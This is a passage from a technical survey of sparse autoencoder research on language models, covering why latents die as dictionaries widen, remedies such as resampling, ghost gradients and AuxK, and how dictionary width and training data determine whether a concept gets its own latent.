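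The bar for entering the top $k$ also rises with width. Simon and colleagues derive how many latents are dead before training starts. They split a latent's input into a constant part, which depends on how well the latent lines up with the average activation vector, and a part that varies from token to token. The quantity $\gamma$ is the size of the average vector divided by the size of the variation. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant part decides the ranking, and the same latents win on every token. The share that never wins is then approximately

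$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. As $n$ grows, $k/n$ shrinks and the dead share approaches 100%. The table applies the formula at $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 3$.

| Width | Dead before training | Alive before training |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 84% | about 1,300 |
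| 131,072 | 97% | about 4,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 99.2% | about 8,100 |

Simon and colleagues' formula implies that a dictionary 128 times as wide starts with only about 6 times as many living latents. They tested the formula by varying $\gamma$, so the effect of width is an inference from their mathematics. The formula is also least accurate for small $\gamma$, and GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1. They were able to train SAEs without any dead latents on every language model they tried, but only at a single modest width.

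The same theory suggests that Anthropic's dead latents died during training. For a dictionary with ReLU and no TopK, the dead share at the start is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, which does not depend on the width. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries all used ReLU without TopK and were trained on the same language model, so they should have started with about the same share of dead latents. Their starting conditions therefore cannot easily explain a rise from 2% to 65%.

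One plausible cause is that a wider dictionary leaves less error for each additional latent to explain. Templeton and colleagues used the same L1 coefficient at all three widths, so the error needed to keep a latent active did not fall as width increased. As other latents explain the common patterns, the remaining error consists increasingly of rare patterns and noise. A latent with a random direction is then less likely to reduce the error by enough to outweigh the L1 penalty.

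Raising $k$ at a fixed width, by contrast, leaves fewer latents dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on text embeddings for medical search, reports that in dictionaries of 9,216 latents, about 29% were dead at $k = 64$, 14% at $k = 128$ and 4% at $k = 256$. This fits the idea that latents die when there are too few firings to share among them.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

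Because a dead latent has no gradient, a remedy has to either reset its weights or create a gradient for it. Bricken and colleagues chose to reset. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 they carried out a procedure they call resampling:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs, and draw one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
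3. Set the dead latent's decoder column to that input, scaled to length 1.
4. Point the encoder weights the same way, at 20% of the average length for living latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimiser's stored averages for those weights.

The new latent therefore starts in a direction that the dictionary represents badly. Its short encoder weights make it fire only weakly at first, to limit how much it disturbs the other latents. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. The last resampling came at step 100,000 of a million, so any latent that died in the remaining 90% of training stayed dead unless it revived on its own.

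In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton reported that the share of dead latents rises with the size of the autoencoder, and that very large autoencoders can easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling. They proposed ghost gradients, which train the dead latents to predict the error left by the other latents. The method runs the SAE a second time using only latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens. It replaces ReLU with an exponential function, whose output and slope are always positive, so every dead latent gets a gradient. It then scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the error, measures the difference between the two, scales that difference to match the main reconstruction error, and adds it to the loss.

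Ghost gradients roughly double the computation needed for training. Jermyn and Templeton argued that this was often worth it, since a dictionary half as wide trained with ghost gradients would take about as much computation as the full-width one without them, and might have as many living latents. Their SAEs had very few dead latents and often none. But a month later Conerly reported in Anthropic's February notes that the large improvement was on one-layer models, and that initial experiments on larger models showed little difference. He also described a bug that had applied the method to all latents at the start of training and turned out to improve the loss. Conerly said his team did not understand well when or why ghost gradients helped.

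Anthropic's next recipe, published on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, used neither method. It raises the L1 coefficient from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to find a useful direction before the full penalty applies. It also lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, so the team saw no need for resampling. Templeton and colleagues based their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on this recipe, and 65% of latents were still dead at a width of 34 million. A recipe that works at one width can therefore fail at a much larger one.

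### Tied initialisation and AuxK

Gao and colleagues combined two countermeasures against dead latents. One is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially reads from the same direction it writes to. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training.

The slope formula above suggests why this helps. When the encoder and decoder start in unrelated directions, a latent that fires on $x$ adds a vector unrelated to $x$. This makes the reconstruction worse about half the time, and in those cases training reduces the activation. When they start in the same direction, a latent fires only if its direction is partly present in $x$, so adding some of it usually reduces the error.

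Their other countermeasure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which provides the extra updates for latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. On each token they take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest values, and use them alone to predict the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

where $z_{\text{aux}}$ holds the activations of those dead latents and is zero elsewhere. The full loss is

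$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" typically sets $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the model's dimension, such as 512 for GPT-2 small. Training was not very sensitive to either choice. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, because the main pass has already computed the encoder's values for all latents.

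Gao and colleagues tested measures against dead latents by training SAEs with 2 million latents and $k = 32$ on GPT-2 small, with and without each measure. They attribute the reduction in dead latents mostly to the combination of AuxK and tied initialisation. With either or both, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally fell. Without any countermeasure, up to 90% of latents were dead. Tied initialisation also substantially improved reconstruction in a separate test with 128,000 latents.

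However, AuxK usually applies ReLU to the dead latents' values, so a latent whose value is negative on every token still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly prevents new deaths. As living latents' activations shrink, some fall below zero and die. AuxK gives the outranked latents a gradient that helps them stay positive. It did not noticeably speed up the bias shift that revives latents negative from the start.

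This limit matters most when the average activation is large compared with the variation. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, and AuxK cut that to about 25%. When Simon and colleagues instead started the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant part of each latent's input, almost no latents were dead at any point in training. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024, starting the bias at the geometric median of a sample, but the formula for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet encoder does not subtract a bias from the activations.

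Another fix is to replace the ReLU inside AuxK with a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of a vision-language model, uses this version. In a test on artificial data, latents that were always negative received a gradient under the leaky ReLU but not under the standard one.

### What recent training recipes achieve

Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 nearly eliminate dead latents in dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents, mostly with AuxK. In the embedding study described above, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% in a dictionary of 9,216 latents with $k = 64$. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses AuxK with 256 latents, a coefficient of 1/32 and tied initialisation. At its recorded checkpoints, no SAE had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384.

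*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports on dictionaries of 65,536 latents, of which at least 99% are alive with the auxiliary loss. In runs of 50 million tokens without that loss, on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, 61%, 83% and 78% of latents were dead. Scoring latents by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation vector, lowered these shares to 41%, 72% and 28%. The encoder's scoring rule therefore affects how many latents die, but much less than the auxiliary loss does.

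In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to reduce dead latents in JumpReLU dictionaries. They add a "pre-act loss", a small penalty on latents whose input falls below their threshold, which gives inactive latents a gradient that pushes them back towards firing. They also set the initial biases so that every latent starts out firing at a chosen rate.

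These results are good evidence that AuxK works at moderate widths, but OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary is 256 times as wide as the widest dictionary tested here. The 2024 figures of 7% and 65% are therefore still the main published evidence of how many latents die in dictionaries with tens of millions of latents.

### Dead or merely rare

Some latents that seem dead only fire rarely. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $f$, the chance that it does not fire in $T$ tokens is about $e^{-fT}$. The table gives this chance for windows of 2 million tokens (used in ghost gradients), 10 million (used by Templeton and Gao) and about 102 million (used in resampling).

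| True firing rate | Silent for 2 million | Silent for 10 million | Silent for 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1 million | 14% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| One in 10 million | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| One in 50 million | 96% | 82% | 13% |
| One in 200 million | 99% | 95% | 60% |

Widening a dictionary moves more latents into the lower rows, so the fixed window accounts for some of the rise in the dead share. The effect of mislabeling a rare latent as dead depends on the remedy. Resampling erases whatever the latent has learned, which is a reason to use a long window, as Bricken and colleagues did. AuxK only adds a gradient to the latent's existing weights.

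Most of the 65% of latents that were dead in Anthropic's 34-million dictionary were probably dead in the stronger sense, rather than just rare. The log-normal curves that fit narrower dictionaries have spreads of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 decades. If firing rates in the 34-million dictionary had a spread of 0.8 decades and an L0 of 300, the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues give, about 6% of latents would fire less than once in 10 million tokens. With an L0 of 100, about 18% would. Reaching 65% would take a spread of 1.3 to 1.5 decades.

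In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs with an L0 of 15 had many dead latents even with an auxiliary loss, especially those trained with nested dictionaries of increasing size. Some latents still fired occasionally but were marked as dead because they did not fire within the measurement window. The benchmark's developers suspect that training had settled on poor solutions.

A latent can also fire without being useful. Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. Bricken and colleagues found that more of these latents die with longer training. The number of dead latents can therefore rise because latents that were already useless stopped firing, and it can be low even when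 many live latents are useless.

### Training length

Wide dictionaries also get too little training for their size. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths until the loss had nearly stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew approximately as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. The typical firing rate falls faster than that, roughly as $1/n$ if $k$ and the shape of the distribution stay the same.

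| Increase in width | Increase in tokens to convergence | Typical firing rate | Firings per latent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.0 to 4.5-fold | 1/10 | 40 to 45% as many |
| 100-fold | 16 to 20-fold | 1/100 | 16 to 20% as many |
| 1,000-fold | 63 to 89-fold | 1/1,000 | 6 to 9% as many |

A dictionary ten times as wide is trained on about four times as many tokens, but its rarest latents fire about ten times less often. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. They also found that the largest learning rate that still converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width. At ten times the width, the rarest latents therefore get less than half as many updates, each about a third as large.

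Keeping the number of firings per latent the same at every width would require training tokens to grow in proportion to the width. Training compute is roughly proportional to width times tokens, so a dictionary ten times wider would then need about 100 times as much compute, compared with 40 to 45 times under the measured exponents. Bricken and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2023, suggesting that an SAE might need a substantial part of the language model's training text to learn rare latents.

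Researchers who train very wide dictionaries have stopped earlier than that. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of steps for their 34-million-latent run to minimise the loss for a given amount of compute. Under that rule, the best width grew somewhat faster with the compute budget than the best number of steps did, so each latent fired fewer times in larger runs. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens but did not have enough compute to reach convergence. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would have fired about 4,000 times in that run.

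More training does not always reduce the dead share, however. Bricken and colleagues list too many training steps among the causes of dead latents, along with too high a learning rate, too small a batch and repeated data. Gao and colleagues saw the dead count fall as training went on, perhaps because of their countermeasures, which include AuxK. If dead latents seldom revive, extra steps give more latents the chance to die, but if AuxK keeps reviving them, extra steps give them more chances to find a useful direction.

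### Failed optimisation or nothing left to find

Most of the dead latents in the medical-embedding and GPT-2 small dictionaries must have come from the training method. The auxiliary loss reduced the dead share from 29% to 0.4% in the medical embeddings, and tied initialisation and AuxK had a similarly large effect on the 2-million-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small. If the latents had died mainly because the language model had no more features for them to represent, a better training method would not have helped much at the same width.

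A latent may be alive without representing anything, though. AuxK trains dead latents to reduce whatever error remains, including noise, so it could produce latents that fire without matching a feature. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly with one active latent per token by covering the space with meaningless directions.

A comparison with noise shows that the added latents do find some structure. When SAEs of several widths were trained on 768-dimensional random Gaussian data, which has no structure, the reconstruction error fell only as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the dictionary width. On activations from GPT-2 small, also 768-dimensional, it fell as about $n^{-0.26}$. Doubling the width therefore reduced the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on real activations. This is evidence that there was more to learn at those widths,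 but it does not show that the structure consists of separate features that a person could name.

Simon and colleagues measured concepts directly in ESM3, using 187 labels from a protein database. They counted a concept as found if at least one latent predicted it with an $F_1$ score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7.

| Width | Concepts found, ordinary training | Concepts found, bias started at the centre |
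|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Starting the bias at the centre of the activations found more concepts with 2,048 latents than ordinary training did with 8,192, so ordinary training had missed concepts that were present in the activations. Widening the dictionary still had diminishing returns after this fix, as the first doubling added 21 concepts and the second added 6. This could be because the remaining labels are harder to find, or because ESM3 does not represent some of them.

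For language models, the evidence that some features remain unfound comes mainly from wider dictionaries. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues kept finding more latents, and rarer ones, as they widened the dictionary up to 131,072 latents, and concluded that they had not exhausted the model's features. Nobody has shown that there were features left for the 22 million dead latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary to represent, because that would require training those latents successfully and then checking what they represent. Gao and colleagues kept most of their 16 million latents alive, but reported that many of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

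## How wide must a dictionary be before a concept gets its own latent?

As a rule of thumb, a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent once the number of live latents in the dictionary matches the average number of tokens between mentions of the concept. For a name that appears once in 3 million tokens, that is about 3 million live latents. The rule comes from a single 2024 experiment on three dictionaries. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that common concepts get latents before rare ones, but does not test the rule's numbers.

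### How the experiment worked

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how completely their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries covered a family of concepts, for example whether every major city had a latent. They tested each concept in three steps.

1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents with the largest activations and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
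3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

A latent that passes is a dedicated latent, meaning its best description singles out one specific concept. The rule is strict about general latents but accepts latents that cover only part of a concept. A latent described as representing mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman fails, and one described as representing them, "especially" Feynman, barely passes. A city still counts as covered if a wider dictionary has several latents for different aspects of it and none for the city as a whole.

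Coverage rose with width but was incomplete even at 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has many more features than they found. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can represent something specific by combining general features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. A concept without its own latent may therefore still be present in the reconstruction.

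To find out which concepts get latents, "Scaling Monosemanticity" examines 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). The concepts vary widely in frequency, and each can be expressed by a single word without much ambiguity. The paper estimates each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side.

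### The threshold

Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and elements that appeared rarely or not at all did not have one. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was about the same in all four categories and lower in the wider dictionaries. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

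| Width | Live latents | 1/(live latents) | Mentions in 10 million tokens at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.73 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.85 |

The team then multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents and plotted the chance of finding a latent against the result. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, and their common shape resembled a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) when the frequency axis was logarithmic. One formula with this behaviour is

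$$P(f) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{c}{f\,N}\right)^{b}}$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency, $N$ is the number of live latents, $c$ is a constant slightly below 1, and $b$ sets how steep the curve is. The chance is exactly one half when $f = c/N$. With $b = 1$, a concept ten times as common as the threshold would have a latent 91% of the time, and one ten times rarer would have one 9% of the time.

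The overlap depends on counting only live latents. The three dictionaries had very different shares of dead latents, so multiplying by total width instead would have put the widest dictionary's curve about 2.8 times further to the right than the narrowest's.

A sigmoid also means that frequency alone does not decide whether a concept gets a latent. Near the threshold, some concepts have one and others of the same frequency do not. Some of this is probably noise in the frequency estimates and human judgements, and some may be chance in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and found that only 30% of latents were shared. It also compared up to nine SAEs on a smaller model, and some latents were still unique to one SAE. With one dictionary at each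 width, nobody can tell whether a particular missing borough cannot get a latent at that width or just did not get one in that run.

### Extrapolating to a billion latents

Templeton and colleagues use the overlap to predict that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have one that uniquely represents a concept appearing once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many live latents as their widest dictionary had.

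They speculate that Zipf's law explains the pattern. Suppose the $r$-th most common concept has frequency $C/r$, and a dictionary with $N$ live latents has one for each of the $N$ most common concepts. The rarest concept it covers then has frequency $C/N$, so the frequency threshold for a concept to get its own latent is inversely proportional to $N$.

The size of the threshold fits this picture less well than its slope does. The most common English word, "the", makes up roughly 6% of running text, so $C$ for words is about 0.06. At the widest dictionary's threshold of $8.5 \times 10^{-8}$, Zipf's law gives a word rank of about 700,000. Real word counts fall off faster than the law at such ranks, so the actual rank would be even lower. The dictionary had 11.7 million live latents, so even one for every word down to that rank would make up at most 6% of the total. The rest must represent other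 things, such as phrases, code, grammar and abstract ideas, or duplicate one another.

The billion-latent figure is sensitive to how fast the threshold falls as the number of live latents, $N$, grows. Suppose the threshold falls as $N^{-s}$, where the simple rule has $s = 1$. The three dictionaries cover only an 11-fold range of live latents. Over that range, if $s$ were 0.8 or 1.2, the threshold of the widest dictionary relative to the narrowest would differ from the simple rule's by a factor of about 1.6, which would be hard to notice with so few concepts per category. The billion-latent figure extrapolates a further 85-fold. Starting from the widest dictionary's threshold, a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need about 3 billion live latents with $s = 0.8$ and about 480 million with $s = 1.2$.

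A dictionary would need far more than a billion latents for a billion of them to be live. If 65% of latents died, as in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, it would need 2.9 billion. If the number of live latents kept growing in proportion to width to the power 0.7, as it did across the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, it would need about 19 billion.

The amount of training text is another obstacle. Templeton and colleagues point out that showing the SAE each concept a fixed number of times takes text in proportion to the number of latents learned. In the run that produced Gao and colleagues' widest dictionary, a concept at the threshold, which appears once in about 15 million tokens, came up about 2,700 times. It would take about 2.7 trillion tokens for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to come up as often.

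This assumption about data can hold even though, in the training-length measurements, the tokens needed for the loss to stop improving grew more slowly than the width. Rare concepts contribute little to the loss, so it can level off while their latents are still poorly trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and found a similar difference. Reconstruction and related measures needed substantially less data than current large-scale runs use, while independent runs learned the same latents more reliably as the data grew. The proportional rule is therefore plausible for rare latents, though no one has yet measured how many examples a latent needs.

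Templeton and colleagues think the model quite likely has orders of magnitude more features than they found. They estimate that finding all of them in every layer would take much more computation than training the language model itself, which they call untenable. They propose either reducing the computation SAEs need or finding ways to learn rare features from less data.

### What a count of names measures

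Searching for a name between two spaces both overcounts and undercounts how often concepts appear. The team mentions the element lead, whose count includes every use of "lead" as an ordinary word. The search also misses names followed by a comma or a full stop, names in other languages, and passages that discuss a thing without naming it.

These errors affect the size of the threshold more than its slope. If the search found only a third of the real occurrences of every concept, each true threshold would be three times as high, but the curves would still overlap after rescaling. The inverse relation between frequency and live latents is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that the constant is just under 1. Counting concepts another way could raise or lower the constant several-fold.

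The method for finding latents could also miss some dedicated ones. It would not count a latent that ranked sixth on the last token or one that fired only on an earlier token of the name. The language model that writes the explanations may describe a latent for a rare element as one for chemical elements in general. Errors like these would make coverage of rare concepts look worse than it is, but they are unlikely to explain why the threshold moved with width, since the team used the same procedure on all three dictionaries.

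The experiment tested the rule only on elements, cities, animals and foods, in one layer of one model. These concepts have common one-word names, so a word search can estimate how often they occur in a corpus. That method doesn't work for sarcasm or errors in code, although the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries have latents for both. The rule might still hold for such concepts, but testing it would require another way to measure how often they occur.

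### A name's frequency and a latent's firing rate

A concept can get its own latent even if it appears far less often than a typical latent fires. With $N$ live latents, the threshold is a frequency of about $1/N$, while the average live latent fires on $L_0/N$ of tokens, or $L_0$ times as often. At 34 million latents and an L0 of up to 300, the average live latent can fire as often as once in 39,000 tokens, while a concept at the threshold appears once in 11.7 million.

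A dedicated latent that fired only when the name appeared would be one of the rarest in the dictionary. If L0 is 300 and firing rates are log-normally distributed with a spread of 0.8 decades, the widest in the evidence from narrower dictionaries, only about 1.5% of live latents would fire less often than a name at the threshold appears.

A latent dedicated to a concept probably fires more often than the concept's name appears. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 34-million-latent dictionary responds to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Many country latents fire on passages that describe the country as well as on its name. A long name can also span several tokens, with the latent firing on each. Together these effects could raise a latent's firing rate well above the frequency of the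 name, so a histogram of firing rates is not a reliable measure of concept coverage.

The 10-million-token window used to count live latents can miss rare ones. A concept at the widest dictionary's threshold appears on average 0.85 times in that window, and if its appearances were independent, it would have a 43% chance of not appearing at all. A latent that fired only on the concept's name would then often count as dead, even though the experiment's prompt would make it fire and the rater would find it. The count of live latents would be too low, and the threshold would look closer to $1/N$ than it is. The effect is likely modest, because dedicated latents fire on more than the name and most of the dead latents in that dictionary were probably not just rare.

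### Tests on other models and on artificial data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide the closest recent test of the general idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up at most $K$ of $M$ fixed directions, called atoms. They prove that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents, trained with a suitable sparsity, approximately recovers the most prevalent atoms in its training data. As the dictionary grows, it keeps those and adds rarer ones. The proof requires the dictionary's loss to be within a constant factor of the best possible. In its basic form, it also requires that, for any two atoms, each appears in some text without the other, since no method could separate two atoms that always occur together.

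In tests with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. This is good evidence that wider dictionaries mostly add to what narrower ones learn. The position of the threshold is still unknown, because the theorem gives the order in which dictionaries recover atoms but not the frequency at which a dictionary of a given width stops. The 30% of latents without a consistent match show that real dictionaries follow that order only roughly.

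Artificial data allows a harder test, because the researchers know every feature in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the data are sparse combinations of 3,200 features, which are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature to have its own, and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained 67 to 73% of the variance. When some features were rarer than others, all four designs captured only the most frequent.

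This result counts against the simplest reading of the threshold, in which $N$ live latents cover the $N$ most common features. The SAEs in this test had enough latents for every feature but still missed the rare ones. *SynthSAEBench* also notes that very rare features are hard to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. Rare concepts need a wider dictionary, but training must also assign some of the added latents to them.

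Evidence from real text with human labels is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests GPT-2 SAEs of several sizes on eight labeled benchmark datasets. For each dataset, a simple classifier predicted the label from the activation of one latent. Its accuracy did not rise steadily with width, and the pattern varied by dataset. This need not contradict the threshold, because benchmark labels tend to be broad properties that many texts share, and even a narrow dictionary may have a latent for those. The results suggest that widening helps mainly with concepts that are too rare to have a latent at the current width.

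None of these studies repeats Templeton and colleagues' comparison, at several widths, of how often named concepts occur and whether they have their own latents. An open replication would be feasible, since Google DeepMind's second Gemma Scope suite has dictionaries from 16,000 to 1 million latents, a 64-fold range that is wider than the original's 32-fold range. It would need a good estimate of how often each concept appears in the SAE's training text, and ideally several dictionaries per width.

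### Whose frequency matters

A concept can occur at different frequencies in the language model's training data and in the SAE's. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, the two frequencies were almost the same because Anthropic trained the SAEs on a mixture very similar to the model's pretraining data. Templeton and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell which frequency determines whether a concept gets a latent.

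In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a general text collection, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots.

The test concept was refusal. Earlier work had identified a refusal direction in chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. The chat-trained SAE had a latent close to this direction. The general SAE had no latent as close, and it took more than 32 of its latents together to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent of the chat-trained SAE did. The team's explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so an SAE with 32,000 latents has too few to devote one to them.

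The team also trained SAEs on the base model from which the chat model was made. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with data from the Pile. For this concept, therefore, the training data mattered more than the version of the model. The team calls the results preliminary and trained only one SAE per combination.

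Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different text distributions and found that 26 to 59% of latents matched between any two SAEs. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, mostly produced no matches. Their theory predicts the overlap between SAEs, because an atom that is common in both sets of text should appear in both dictionaries.

The model's own training data still matters, because an SAE cannot recover a concept the model does not represent. If the model represents a concept, the evidence suggests that whether it gets a latent depends largely on how often it appears in the SAE's training data.

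### Oversampling and specialised dictionaries

If the SAE's data is what counts, adding text about a rare concept should lower the width needed to find it. Let $a$ be the share of the mixture that comes from text on the subject, and let the concept have frequency $f_{\text{gen}}$ in general text and $f_{\text{dom}}$ in text on the subject. Its frequency in the mixture is

$$f_{\text{mix}} = (1-a)\,f_{\text{gen}} + a\,f_{\text{dom}}$$

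and the threshold rule gives a required number of live latents of about $1/f_{\text{mix}}$. The table applies this to an invented concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text and once in a million tokens of text on its subject.

| Share of text on the subject | Frequency in the mixture | Live latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 million |
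| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 91 million |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |

If a tenth of the training text were about the subject, the required width would fall a hundredfold. Nobody has tested these figures, but several experiments support the direction of the effect.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet and described the results in a short note in September 2024. They looked for latents specific to biological weapons and found few, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents. The closest ones concerned dangerous or illegal goods in general. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the most useful latent for recognising harmful prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens. The note gives examples but no counts, so we can't tell from it how much wider the dictionary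 would have had to be to get the same result without the added text.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, fine-tuned an existing SAE on text about one subject. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from the middle of Google's Gemma 2B model. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search model to find 13.9 million similar tokens in a general web collection. They then trained the SAE on those tokens for 1,000 more steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of the original SAE on the whole collection.

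To see which rare words the two SAEs covered, the researchers listed the ten output tokens that each latent most promotes. They then grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and checked what share of each group appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a much higher share of the rare tokens at the same width and an L0 of 100. This measure is looser than the one in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, because a token can appear on a latent's list without the latent being dedicated to it.

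Another test compared widths directly, using a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The classifier had been trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender, and the researchers used SAE latents to find and remove the gender information. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Dictionary | Latents | Worst-group accuracy |
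|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% |
| Specialised, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% |

The specialised dictionary with an eighth of the latents did slightly better than the full general one. To shrink the dictionary, the researchers kept the first 4,096 latents regardless of what they represented, so fine-tuning had to rebuild much of what was lost.

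Fine-tuning on a subject still favours the most common concepts within it. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues changed the loss as well as the data. They replaced the average loss over tokens with a tilted loss,

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$ of a batch of $m$ tokens. As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows it approaches the loss on the worst token. A large $t$ therefore gives badly reconstructed tokens, which are often rare ones, much more influence. In the physics SAEs, a larger tilt increased the share of rare tokens covered. The cost was slightly higher average error, and latents that fired more broadly, so better coverage of rare concepts did not always mean one latent per concept.

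*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) takes the argument further, using SAEs trained only on medical text. It reports latents that are more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope, and concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. The evidence for that conclusion is that little structure remains in the SAE's reconstruction error. But the error can be small even when many concepts share latents, as in the New York City example, so it does not establish that each medical concept has its own latent.

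Specialised dictionaries lose accuracy on other text. In the refusal experiment, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance on conversations and 74% on the Pile, while the Pile-trained SAE explained 81% on the Pile and 75% on conversations. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train one SAE and reuse it for any task, but now consider that much less likely to work. Choosing the data also requires knowing in advance which subject matters. General dictionaries are appealing partly because they can turn up features nobody thought to look for, and extra text on a chosen subject does not help with those.

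## How should a dictionary divide its latents between common and rare features?

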